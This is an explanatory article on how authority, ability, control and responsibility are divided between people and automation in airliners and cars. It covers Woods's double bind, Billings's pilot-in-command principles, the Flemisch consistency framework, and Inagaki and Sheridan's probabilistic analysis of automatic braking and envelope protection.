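# Authority, Ability, Control and Responsibility in Shared Human-Automation Control

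## How people and automation share control, and where the rule comes from

People and automated systems often work together. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while pilots monitor it, a car keeps to its lane under a driver's supervision, and diagnostic software proposes a fault that an engineer must confirm. Human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, examines four properties of such arrangements. Authority is what each party is allowed to do, ability is what each can do adequately, and control is the influence each actually has on events. Responsibility is either a duty beforehand or liability and blame afterwards. Researchers in the field have long argued that the four should be consistent with one another, and in particular that nobody should have more responsibility than their authority, ability and control can support.

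An airline pilot can be responsible for a task that automation performs entirely. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a report for NASA, described digital autopilots that controlled an airliner's attitude and thrust from takeoff to the landing roll-out, the run along the runway after touchdown. Under the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot in command is responsible for the outcome however much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, told an industry audience that a pilot can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (*Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Aerospace America, 2026).

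Federal regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority, so the pilot in this example may switch the autopilot off at any time. But the pilot may lack the ability to take over, which requires noticing a rare failure and responding at once, often in a situation that pilots seldom practise and with manual skills that have faded. Pritchett said that most automation cannot detect when it has reached its limits and alert the pilot. She also cited a 1951 National Research Council report in support of the view that people are poor monitors.

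### Dividing the work

In engineering design, function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to the person and which to the machine. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014) defines it as the assignment of a team's functions to all its members, human and automated, and notes that each way of dividing the work creates further work to coordinate it. For example, to space aircraft on their way into an airport, a controller on the ground can work out the speed each aircraft needs and radio it to the crew, or the crew can manage the interval with equipment on board. The aircraft may fly the same path either way, but different information has to pass between cockpit and ground.

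Under supervisory control, the machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Billings described flying as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft's attitude steady, an intermediate loop holds a heading or an altitude, and the outermost follows the route. Early autopilots handled only part of the inner loop. A pilot who enters a route into a modern flight management computer hands the routine work of all these loops to the automation and becomes a manager of the flight. The pilot must also program and monitor the automation, which offsets some of the saved effort. Billings cited observations that automation lowers workload in cruise, when pilots already have little to do, and may raise it during climb and descent, when they are already busy.

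In shared control, the person and the machine act on the system at the same time. For example, a driver steers while a lane-keeping system applies its own force to the steering wheel, and the car's path depends on both. In traded control, they take turns, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. Two human pilots trade control with a fixed exchange of words so that both know who is flying, and designers of automation need some equivalent for handovers between a person and a machine.

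The engineering society SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation for road vehicles, from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. A Level 3 system drives by itself in the conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system prompts them to. The two levels can feel much the same from the driver's seat, but the driver's duties differ. A Level 2 driver is in roughly the position of the airline pilot, usually with far less training and less time to react.

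### Authority and responsibility in management theory

The idea that authority and responsibility belong together is older than any of these machines. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, put it second, after the division of work, in a list of management principles he published in 1916. He defined authority as "the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience", in the wording given by HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management*, and saw responsibility as its natural consequence. The longer extract in *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* shows that he meant responsibility after the fact, meaning the reward or penalty that goes with the exercise of power.

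Fayol made the opposite complaint to the pilot's, objecting to people who have power and escape its consequences. He thought that senior civil servants exercised authority without responsibility, and so deserved lower pay than commercial managers. Later textbooks made the principle symmetrical, so that neither authority nor responsibility should exceed the other. In *Barnard versus Urwick*, a Japanese study of the dispute that followed, Haruki Iino (1975) found the symmetrical version in nearly every textbook of organisation and management, under such names as parity, equality and correspondence.

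The dispute began with Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive and management theorist. Barnard held that responsibility exceeds authority in most posts in formal organisations, and that the textbook principle contradicted his own experience and observation. Lyndall Urwick and other defenders of the traditional view answered him. Barnard was describing how organisations are, so one can accept his observation and still regret the shortfall in authority. But his observation makes the principle harder to apply to machines. If managers are routinely responsible for more than they have authority over, and their organisations still function, an engineer needs some further reason to worry about the same shortfall in a cockpit or a car.

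### Woods and the double bind

Part of that reason emerged when computers began to take over decisions as well as manual work. Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the last, engineers used computers to help make and carry out operators' decisions. Operators remained responsible for abnormal conditions, an arrangement that Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) calls the "classic" approach.

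Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, examined how such an arrangement affects the user by analysing a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind that expert-system developers had in mind. The user starts a session, the machine requests data, the user supplies them, and the machine proposes a solution that the user can accept or override. The user's role is to fetch data and filter out bad answers. The user remains responsible for the outcome and has, in principle, the authority to overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority existed in practice.

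Woods argued that a user who in practice can only accept or reject the machine's output is in danger of a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Some users will always reject the output, if necessary by finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable. Others will leave the decision to the computer, because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding it would be too serious. Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes on both authority and responsibility and acts as the primary problem solver. A computer consultant also takes over the problem, but the person who consulted it remains responsible.

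Woods also saw a problem of ability. A user can filter out wrong answers only by recognising them, and researchers at the time knew very little about how well people do this or how much expertise it takes. People who no longer work through such problems may also lose that expertise. Woods quoted a 1984 account of integrated-circuit design in which a program lays out the circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to finish. The engineer does not know why the program placed things as it did and has to rethink the whole problem. Woods concluded that a human and a machine coupled in this way were unlikely to do better than the machine alone and might do worse.

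Woods was mostly reasoning about a system he had made up. For the double bind itself, he pointed to earlier reports on non-AI decision aids and industrial control automation, but gave no figures. The 1985 article is therefore best read as a prediction about how a certain design will affect its users.

*Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, the physician Richard Cook and other colleagues, defines the double bind generally as having responsibility for an outcome but lacking the authority to take the actions one sees as necessary. In 1985 Woods had presented the bind as a pair of bad habits a user might fall into, but the book treats it mainly as exposure to blame. For example, a practitioner who receives advice from diagnostic software can be blamed in hindsight for ignoring it if it proves correct, for following it if it proves mistaken, or for rightly distrusting it but then failing to solve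 the problem unaided.

The same bind can arise without computers. The fullest example in *Behind Human Error* comes from Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant in the years after the Three Mile Island accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the plant's managers required staff to follow them verbatim. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from an inadequate procedure, but also if they followed it and got a poor result. Licensed staff faced personal fines for errors. They could request a change to a procedure, but the process was slow and cumbersome, so they developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

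In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described the same trap in terms of procedures. Operators can fail to adapt a procedure when the situation requires it, or they can try to adapt it and fail.

Authority and responsibility do get separated, but how much harm this does is less certain. *Behind Human Error* calls the research "limited but consistent" and cites two studies, Hirschhorn's and one of people working with an expert system, for the conclusion that the separation weakens an operation's ability to handle surprises that go beyond planned routines. Two studies are limited evidence for a general law. The nuclear plant case also suggests a point missing from Barnard's objection: people held responsible for more than they have the authority to decide may not accept the arrangement. Workers at the plant secretly took back some of the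 missing authority, and nobody could check how they used it.

### Billings and the pilot in command

Billings turned the concern into principles for the design of airliners. He reasoned that because the human operator will continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of flight, the operator must be in command. To be in command, the operator must be involved, either by flying the aircraft directly or by managing the people and machines that do, and this requires a steady flow of information. Automated systems can fail, so the pilot must be able to monitor them, and they must normally behave predictably enough for the pilot to notice when something is wrong. People also fail, so the automation should monitor the pilot. Each needs information about the other's intent to do this monitoring.

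Most of these requirements concern ability. The pilot already had nearly unlimited formal authority, but a pilot who is uninformed and uninvolved cannot use it. Billings accordingly wrote, in the version that *Behind Human Error* quotes, that people must retain "effective authority" if they are to remain responsible for safe operation.

That formula is conditional, so it can be satisfied either by giving the pilot effective command or by no longer holding the pilot responsible. Billings treated the pilot's responsibility as settled. He wanted people at the centre of the system because they can reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. One of his examples of an unpredictable failure was the engine that broke apart on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. A Level 3 car is an attempt to remove the human's responsibility instead, since the driver does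 not have to watch the road while the system is driving. Engineers still dispute whether the human should have final authority in every situation, including emergencies that unfold too fast for a human to respond.

Billings applied the same reasoning to air traffic control. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, a 2014 magazine editorial, Dekker recalled working as Billings's research assistant at Ohio State University when planners were enthusiastic about Free Flight, a scheme under which aircraft would no longer keep to fixed routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers would be unable to detect every conflict between aircraft and would have to rely on automation. Billings replied that everyone would still hold controllers responsible, and that this was untenable unless they had full authority. In Dekker's account, Billings thought it unsafe and unethical to build systems that limited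 controllers' authority without making this obvious to them.

### What kind of claim the rule is

The rule that grew out of this work is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, ability or actual control. Later writers made the rule more exact by adding that authority may not exceed ability either. But evidence that an arrangement is unsafe need not show that it is unethical, or vice versa.

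As a claim about fairness, the rule mainly concerns blame and liability after the event. Dekker treats it this way in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, calling it unfair to make people responsible for things they have little or no authority over. The claim has to be tested with moral argument and difficult cases, such as Barnard's executives or parents who answer for what their children do, because accident statistics cannot refute it.

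As a claim about safe design, the rule concerns duties that someone assigns in advance. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit Woods with first identifying the mismatch between authority and responsibility. They define it as a case in which one agent carries out a task and a different agent is responsible for the outcome. They use "authority" for the assignment to execute a task, a narrower sense than permission. The responsible agent then has to obtain information about the task, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps intervene. A plan that lists only who does what omits this extra work, so a designer who relies on it will underestimate the load on the pilot or controller. Ijtsma and colleagues say outright that authority and responsibility need not always coincide, but in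 their view a mismatch creates extra work, which designers can estimate before anybody builds the system.

The rule can also be a claim about how people behave. Woods predicted that users in a double bind would either reject the machine entirely or defer to it. If an experiment showed that they do neither, his case against the computer consultant would be weaker, but the argument from fairness would be unaffected. Fairness and safety don't always go together either. A highly reliable system with a nominal human supervisor may be very safe and still be unfair to that supervisor when it fails. A captain who has knowingly accepted responsibility for everything that happens on board may have no complaint about fairness, but may still be unable to catch the autopilot's error in time.

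## Ability, authority, control and responsibility: definitions and required order

Applying the rule to a particular car or cockpit requires definitions of the four terms and a way to compare them. In 2012, a group led by Frank Flemisch, a former research team leader at the German Aerospace Center, published a framework that provides both. It covers any machine that a person and an automated system control together, although its worked cases are mostly cars. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) added autonomy and accountability to the framework and applied it to AI.

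### The four definitions

In the framework, control means influencing a situation so that it develops or stays the way the controlling party prefers. This usually requires a loop in which the party perceives the situation, selects an action, carries it out and perceives the result. A driver who looks away from the road can still turn the wheel but can't see the result to correct the next movement, so the loop is open. Flemisch and colleagues later described control as influence that passes a threshold, so a party with only a slight effect on events has influence but not control.

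Ability is having the means or skill to perceive, choose and act adequately. It is wider than competence because it includes resources such as time, tools and staff. An excellent driver with half a second to avoid a collision lacks the ability to avoid it. Ability therefore depends on the situation as well as the person, and it can be lost suddenly.

Authority is what an actor may or may not do, and the system's designer normally sets it in advance. Control authority is permission to exercise control under a given division of work between person and machine, while change authority is permission to alter that division. For example, an automated system may have control authority over most of the steering on a motorway without having change authority. It can then suggest a different division, but only the driver can switch to it. One can divide authority more finely into permission to perceive,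 act, change the goal or warn the other party.

Authority here means only permission, so the user of Woods's computer consultant keeps full authority. The loss of "effective authority" that *Behind Human Error* describes in that case would count as a loss of the user's ability and control.

Responsibility covers both the duty assigned beforehand to motivate certain actions and the accountability or blame that follows when someone evaluates what happened. The framework also separates the responsibility an actor feels from the responsibility by which others judge the actor. A driver who has come to think that the car is driving may feel very little of the duty that the law assigns.

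Ability enables control and authority permits it, but an actor with both may still do nothing. A duty assigned beforehand may motivate the actor to act. That duty and what the actor then does together determine what the actor is responsible for afterwards.

### Why the order runs this way

The framework requires that ability be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. Neither inequality follows from the definitions. A company can permit people to do things they are unable to do, and hold them responsible for doing them.

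The first inequality is prudent because an actor given authority without the ability to use it might use it anyway. For example, an automated system permitted to steer in fog when its cameras cannot see the lane markings is dangerous, regardless of who is responsible for the result. The second inequality prevents the unfairness of holding a person responsible without enough authority and ability.

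Together, the inequalities imply that responsibility should not exceed ability either. This follows only if both hold, because an actor with more authority than ability can have a duty that is within its authority but impossible to perform. The framework therefore limits prospective responsibility to the portion of control for which the actor has both authority and ability. These requirements are called double and triple binds, a term adapted from Woods and Dekker. In *Behind Human Error*, a double bind is a trap for the practitioner, whereas here a bind is a relation that a good design maintains.

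A further condition is that whoever had more control should carry more responsibility. If the machine had more control, that responsibility goes to the people and organisations behind it. The framework's extreme example of a breach is an automated system that performs the whole control task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

This condition can fail even when the inequalities hold. For example, a driver may be fully able to take over, be allowed to do so at any time and have agreed to answer for the whole journey, but let the system drive all the way. The driver's responsibility exceeds neither authority nor ability, yet the driver has all the responsibility for a journey that the machine controlled. A designer who checked only the order would approve this arrangement, but would object to it after applying the whole framework. This is roughly how a manufacturer might describe the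 position of a Level 2 driver, assuming that the driver really is able to take over.

Some pressures act in the opposite direction. People who rate their own abilities highly tend to want matching authority. The power to act also sometimes creates a duty to act, as when others hold a bystander responsible for not helping someone in danger when they could have. The framework's example is the line from *Spider-Man* about great power and great responsibility, where power means ability together with control authority. In the framework, this relation is weaker than the inequalities: ability and authority may suggest a responsibility but do not establish one. If the relation were a strict requirement, anyone with the power to prevent a harm would have a duty to prevent it, and responsibility would always rise to the limit that the rule allows.

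### Two ways to write the rule

The framework compares "portions of control" in words and gives no formulas, so the notation below is a reconstruction, and the car examples that go with it are hypothetical. Let *a* be the portion of a control task that an actor is able to perform, *u* the portion that the actor may perform, and *r* the portion for which the actor has prospective responsibility. Each lies between 0, meaning none of the task, and 1, meaning all of it. The consistency rule is then:

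*r* ≤ *u* ≤ *a*

This version sets only an upper limit on responsibility, but the limit becomes an equality if authority and responsibility are both treated as fixed totals to divide up. Suppose that a driver has 0.3 of the authority and the machine has 0.7. The driver's responsibility can then be at most 0.3, and that of the people behind the machine at most 0.7, so the two can add up to 1 only if they are exactly 0.3 and 0.7. This equality is the symmetrical textbook principle that Barnard rejected. It does not follow if authority can overlap, as when driver and machine may both apply the brakes, or if some of the responsibility can remain unassigned.

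The alternative is to list tasks. Let *A* be the set of tasks an actor can perform, *U* the set the actor may perform, and *R* the set for which the actor has prospective responsibility. The rule becomes:

*R* ⊆ *U* ⊆ *A*

The symbol ⊆ means that every task in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The two versions can give different results. For example, suppose steering and braking each count for half of the driving in a car. The driver is able to do both but is allowed only to steer, because the automated system has sole authority over the brakes. The driver is still responsible for braking.

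| | Steering | Braking | Portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's ability | yes | yes | 1 |
| Driver's authority | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Driver's prospective responsibility | no | yes | 0.5 |

The portions satisfy the rule, since 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, but the tasks violate it because braking is in *R* and not in *U*. The driver is responsible for exactly the half of the job that they are not permitted to do. Satisfying the set version of the rule, however, guarantees satisfying the portion version. If a person is permitted to do every task they are responsible for, those tasks cannot outweigh the ones they are permitted to do, however the tasks are weighted.

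Engineers already describe some systems in terms close to the set version. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), each level of automation is a design variant defined by the set of actions available to the automation. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method that lets a person correct a robot as it performs a learned task, sets the human's share separately for each group of the robot's controls. An average over all the groups would hide the kind of mismatch in the steering and braking example.

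Outside vehicle engineering, Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* lists ways the duties in an organisation can go wrong, some of which clearly violate the set version. The holder of a duty may lack the competence or resources to perform it, so *R* is not within *A*. The holder may also lack authority. For example, a department manager has to reduce costs, but the central organisation decides on staffing, so *R* is not within *U*.

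The set version of the rule does not detect other problems on the same list. One is overload, where a person may be able to perform each of their duties separately but not all of them together. This is most likely when they have to handle an exception on top of their normal work. To detect overload, the rule would have to test whether a person can perform all the tasks that fall to them at a given moment together. Another problem is a critical task that nobody is responsible for, which Sommerville finds most common where designers consider only what normally happens. Both versions of the rule set only upper limits, so every inequality holds even if neither the driver nor the manufacturer is responsible for braking. A designer needs a separate requirement that someone be responsible for each task.

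### How to read the diagram

The framework includes a diagram for checking a design by eye. Its horizontal scale runs from manual control on the left to full automation on the right. Each point is a division of control, such as 80% machine and 20% human. Two bars show ability. The upper bar covers the divisions that the human can handle, and the lower bar covers those that the machine can handle.

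In the paper's first case, the human can handle every division of control, so the upper bar runs the full length of the scale. The machine needs at least 20% human control, so its bar stops at 80% machine control, and everything to the right of that is beyond its ability. A designer who offered a mode with 95% machine control would be giving the machine authority beyond its ability.

In the second case, the human can supply at most 40% of the control, perhaps because the driving environment is difficult. The machine can still supply at most 80%, so the human must supply between 20% and 40% and the machine the rest. In the notation above, the two abilities are 0.4 and 0.8, and a workable division exists because they add up to at least 1. If the human's limit fell to 0.1, the total would be 0.9, and a tenth of the task would be left uncovered.

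Smaller bars show control authority and cover only the levels of automation that the designers have built, usually a few short stretches of the scale. A solid outline marks the active level, and dashed outlines mark the others. Arrows show change authority. They are solid where a party may change the division of control and dashed where it may only propose a change. The letter C marks the division of control that should be in force, R marks the division of responsibility, and vertical lines show how much control each party actually exerts.

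A reader can then look for inconsistencies. An authority bar that extends past an ability bar breaks the first inequality. If R lies closer to the manual end than the active authority bar does, the human has a larger share of the responsibility than of the control authority. The lines for actual control should meet and add up to 100%. If there is a gap between them, the human and the automation together are exerting less control than the situation needs, whatever C indicates.

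### Who sets the values

In the framework, these settings are determined mainly by the "meta-system", meaning the people and equipment that develop the machine beforehand and evaluate it afterwards, for instance following an accident. The driver or pilot decides very little. Designers choose which levels of automation exist and who may switch between them, while regulators and courts decide much of what each party is responsible for. Experience from one generation of machines then affects the design of the next. During a journey, it is mainly the driver's ability and actual control that vary, though designers influence how much warning and information the driver gets.

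Sometimes the people outside the vehicle break the rule deliberately. In an emergency design for HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, the driver kept the authority to take control back from the automation even though the emergency left too little time to react. This inconsistency was acknowledged and accepted because the law then required that a driver could always override the system.

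Software can adjust authority while the car is moving, but designers still choose the formula. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) scores the driver from 0 to 1 on ability to avoid a collision and on insight into it. The machine's share of the intervention is (1 − insight) × (1 − ability), subject to a minimum that the designers set. A more capable driver gets more authority, which seems to match the first inequality, but because the formula multiplies the two terms, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. If a driver scored 0.9 for insight and 0.1 for ability, the machine's share would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, unless the minimum was higher, and a driver with hardly any ability would have most of the authority. Setting the machine's share to 1 minus the lower score would give it 0.9.

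The role of outsiders also makes it harder to compare the machine's responsibility with its ability and authority. Automated components cannot take blame, as Sommerville notes, so the responsibility belongs to a manufacturer or operator. But the diagram shows the machine's ability and authority during the journey. A manufacturer exercises its ability and authority by designing, testing and updating the product, mostly before the journey begins. Applying the rule to the manufacturer would mean comparing its responsibility with what it was able and entitled to do at that time.

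### What is a portion of responsibility?

Measurement is the weakest part of the framework. Its scale runs from 0 to 100% without a unit, and engineers who need a number have defined it in different ways. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) weights the driver's steering input by σ and the automatic controller's by 1 − σ, and calls these weights control authorities. They describe how strongly each party affects the steering, so they are closer to control than to permission. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) also divides authority into α and 1 − α, but applies these weights to the cost functions that the driver and the assistance system each try to minimise, rather than to their inputs. The same value, such as 0.5, can therefore produce different steering in the two systems.

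Even a well-defined share of the input may not be a share of control. Suppose the weights are fixed at one half, the driver steers 10 degrees to the left to avoid an obstacle, and the controller steers 10 degrees to the right. The inputs cancel and the car goes straight ahead. Neither wanted that direction, so neither had control in the framework's sense of moving events in a preferred direction. The formula in the first of these two systems handles such conflicts by shifting most of the weight to the driver when the inputs point in opposite directions.

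*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a measure of causal responsibility in which the total across actors can vary. The single R on the diagram instead suggests a fixed quantity, so that more for the driver means less for the manufacturer. Under the measure, an actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on what that actor did. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six voters could have reversed the result, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second.

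The measure distinguishes between two crashes in which neither the driver nor the automatic system braked. If either alone could have stopped the car, the crash depended on each, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If stopping required both to brake, the crash would have depended on one's failure only if the other had braked, so each has a degree of 1/2. A diagram that divided responsibility equally would show the same division for both crashes.

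Blame may also need its own number. In Halpern's example of a firing squad, ten marksmen shoot but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, however, because blame in this scheme depends on what the actor knew or should have known.

According to the framework, numerical shares of responsibility are common after the event, for example when a lawsuit divides a penalty 20–80 between operator and manufacturer. These percentages do not all measure the same thing. *Dividing Responsibility* (2020), an American law review article, explains that in most jurisdictions the judge or jury must now decide whether the injured person was also negligent and how far that negligence contributed to the harm. Under Canadian provincial statutes, according to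 UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, the shares depend on relative blameworthiness, meaning how far each party departed from the standard of care, and not on how strongly each party's actions contributed to the harm. A driver who contributed little to the car's movements but was grossly careless could therefore bear most of the liability. This is hard to reconcile with the condition that whoever had more control carries more responsibility, at least if control means a share of the causal influence.

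According to the framework, responsibility assigned before an event is rarely expressed as a precise number. It is commonly divided into duties, with developers responsible for the machine behaving correctly by the standards of the time and the operator responsible for using it as the manual prescribes. Since the required order concerns duties assigned in advance, the version that treats responsibility as a set of duties is the better test of that order, even though it requires listing tasks and the situations in which they arise.

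Even with the tasks listed, one must still decide what counts as ability. The framework includes an actor's resources, and the abilities of those resources, in the actor's own ability. This makes sense for a captain with a crew, but if an automated driving system counts as one of the driver's resources, the driver is "able" to do whatever the system can do. A driver who could not brake in time would then pass the test because the car normally brakes by itself. The test detects the problem only if one excludes any resource that may be missing when the duty arises. For a driver whose duty is to step in when the automation fails, the relevant ability is what the driver can do without it in the time that remains.

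## Authority: who may act and who may override

Many pilots and engineers hold that a human must always have final authority over an automated system, meaning the power to overrule it at any moment. Their argument draws on the consistency rule and has four steps:

1. The human is responsible for the safety of the aircraft or car.
2. A person should be responsible only for what they have authority over.
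3. A person whom a machine can overrule lacks that authority.
4. Therefore, the human must always be able to override the machine.

Billings's case for keeping pilots in command has roughly this form, and the claim is still made. *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025), from the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, refers to "the pilot's role as the ultimate authority". The law supports step 1 for drivers as well as pilots. Under the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control".

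Step 2 requires that responsibility not exceed authority. Step 3 is too weak to support the conclusion. A captain who may not bank the aircraft beyond a certain angle still has authority over the rest of the flight, so at most the captain should stop being responsible for steeper turns. The argument therefore supports an override only for tasks the human is responsible for. Removing the human's responsibility for a task would also satisfy the requirement.

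The main objection uses step 2 to challenge step 1. The consistency rule also requires that authority not exceed ability, and people are sometimes too slow, too distracted or even unconscious. If they should not have the last word at such moments, then by step 2 they should not be responsible for what happens then, and step 1 has exceptions. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, accordingly question whether it is wise to blame an operator who had almost no time to act, merely because he or she had full authority.

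### When a machine should act without permission

*Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) had already used a probabilistic analysis to reject the principle that a human must always be in control. The analysis allowed for operators who distrust a computer's warnings or misunderstand the situation. The 2012 paper considers a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The car's computer can sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes itself. If it brakes, it takes control from the driver without permission, so its designers have given it change authority as well as control authority.

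The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it steps in only if it finds that the driver is not. Either judgement can be wrong. In a simpler notation than the paper's, the probabilities are:

- *d*, that the computer recognises an unsafe situation as unsafe
- *f*, that it mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one
- *m*, that it correctly finds that a driver is not braking
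- *e*, that it fails to notice that a driver is braking
- *w*, that a driver who hears the warning brakes in time

| True situation | Probability that the computer steps in | Effect of a warning | Effect of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not braking | *d* × *m* | Prevents the crash with probability *w* | Prevents the crash |
| Unsafe, driver already braking | *d* × *e* | May confuse or annoy the driver | Car may brake harder than the driver expected |
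| Safe, driver not braking | *f* × *m* | May make the driver distrust the system | Another car may hit this one from behind |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two judgements go wrong independently. The model also assumes that automatic braking, once it starts, always prevents the crash.

When the driver has failed to react, a warning prevents the crash with probability *d* × *m* × *w*, and automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *m*. Since *w* is at most 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these crashes, and it prevents more if any drivers ignore the warning or respond too late. This is true even if the computer makes many mistakes, but such a computer also brakes more often on a safe road, where a false warning would do less harm than false braking.

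Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these effects separately and do not combine them into one condition. Combining them requires two more pieces of information: how often each situation arises and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that for every emergency in which the driver fails to brake there are *n* safe occasions on which the computer could wrongly step in. Let *C* be the harm done by a crash and *h* the extra harm done by a false braking compared with a false warning. Ignoring the small difference when the driver is already braking, automatic braking is safer overall if:

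*d* × (1 − *w*) × *C* > *n* × *f* × *h*

The left side is the benefit of braking for drivers who would not have responded to a warning, and the right side is the harm from braking on a safe road. The probability *m* applies to both and cancels out.

As a hypothetical example, let *d* be 0.95, *m* 0.99, *w* 0.8, *f* 0.001 and *n* 10,000. In 1,000 emergencies with a driver who fails to brake, warnings would prevent about 752 crashes and automatic braking about 941, or 188 more. Over the same period, the computer would brake wrongly on about 9,900 of ten million safe occasions. There would therefore be about 53 false brakings for each additional crash prevented. Automatic braking would be safer only if a false braking did less than about 1/53 as much extra harm as a crash.

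The computer can make fewer false interventions by waiting for more information. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, so waiting reduces both *f* and *w*. If *f* fell to 0.0001 and *w* to 0.2, automatic braking would be safer even if each false braking did three-quarters as much extra harm as a crash. The case for automatic braking is therefore strongest when the computer acts late, as long as the brakes still have time to work.

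Regulators have also worried that drivers will stop paying attention if they expect the car to rescue them. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) described how this concern had limited automatic emergency braking in Japan, where manufacturers supplied it to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to avoid one. Guidelines from a national research project also required that drivers be able to override an assistance system while it was acting, as they could in the HAVEit vehicles.

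Inagaki thought that drivers were unlikely to rely too heavily on emergency braking. It operates for only a few seconds, so a driver cannot use the time it saves for anything else, and a driver who sees it going wrong has no time to intervene. But drivers who expect the system to work can start paying less attention long before an emergency. Billings cited incident reports suggesting that something similar had happened with altitude alerts and warnings about an aircraft's configuration. Designers had intended these as backups for pilots who missed a step, but after working dependably for a time they had become the main source of alerts. If emergency braking has the same effect, drivers will fail to brake more often, and a comparison limited to what happens after they fail will overstate the system's benefit.

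### Preventing the driver from acting

The same model covers the opposite mistake, where a driver is about to do something dangerous. In the paper's example, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer now checks the driver first, for instance by detecting more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then the traffic. It can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Stiffening the wheel counts as soft because the driver can overcome it with extra force.

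Hard protection prevents the collision whenever the computer correctly detects both the driver's intention and the danger. For soft protection or a warning, the probability of preventing the collision is the probability of correct detection multiplied by the probability that the driver then gives up the manoeuvre. All three are equally likely to interfere wrongly with a safe lane change, but a driver can disregard a false warning or push through a stiff wheel, whereas hard protection prevents the lane change.

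Inagaki and Sheridan treat that lost chance as an inconvenience, but it could be much worse if the driver were swerving to avoid a pedestrian the computer had not detected. Hard protection is therefore safest only if the computer has enough information about the situation that drivers who insist are usually wrong. The computer is also more likely to misjudge the driver here than in the braking case, because detecting a driver's intention early is harder than detecting whether a foot is on the brake.

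Drivers also seem to object more when a machine stops them from acting than when it acts for them. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, which the paper summarises without figures, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. The simulated computer made no errors, so the difference was not due to mistaken interventions. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but may resist one that forbids what they want to do.

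### Limits in Airbus and Boeing aircraft

Airliners have used both hard and soft protection for decades. Envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Airbus largely introduced the technology with the A320 in 1988, according to the company's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023). Computers process the pilot's inputs before any control surface on the wings or tail moves, so they can block a command that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far.

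Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, compared the Airbus limits with those in the Boeing 777. An Airbus pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity), although the structure has a 50% safety margin and should withstand about 3.8 g. In a 777, the controls become heavier and warnings sound as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can pull harder and exceed it. The pilot can also take direct control with a single switch. According to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, Boeing's stated philosophy is that the pilot is the final authority.

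Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft design for ALPA, wanted an override for emergencies. A pilot about to hit a mountain might prefer to risk damaging the aircraft, since, as Rogers put it, "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Supporters of this view cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The forces reached 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, but the crew regained control and landed in San Francisco.

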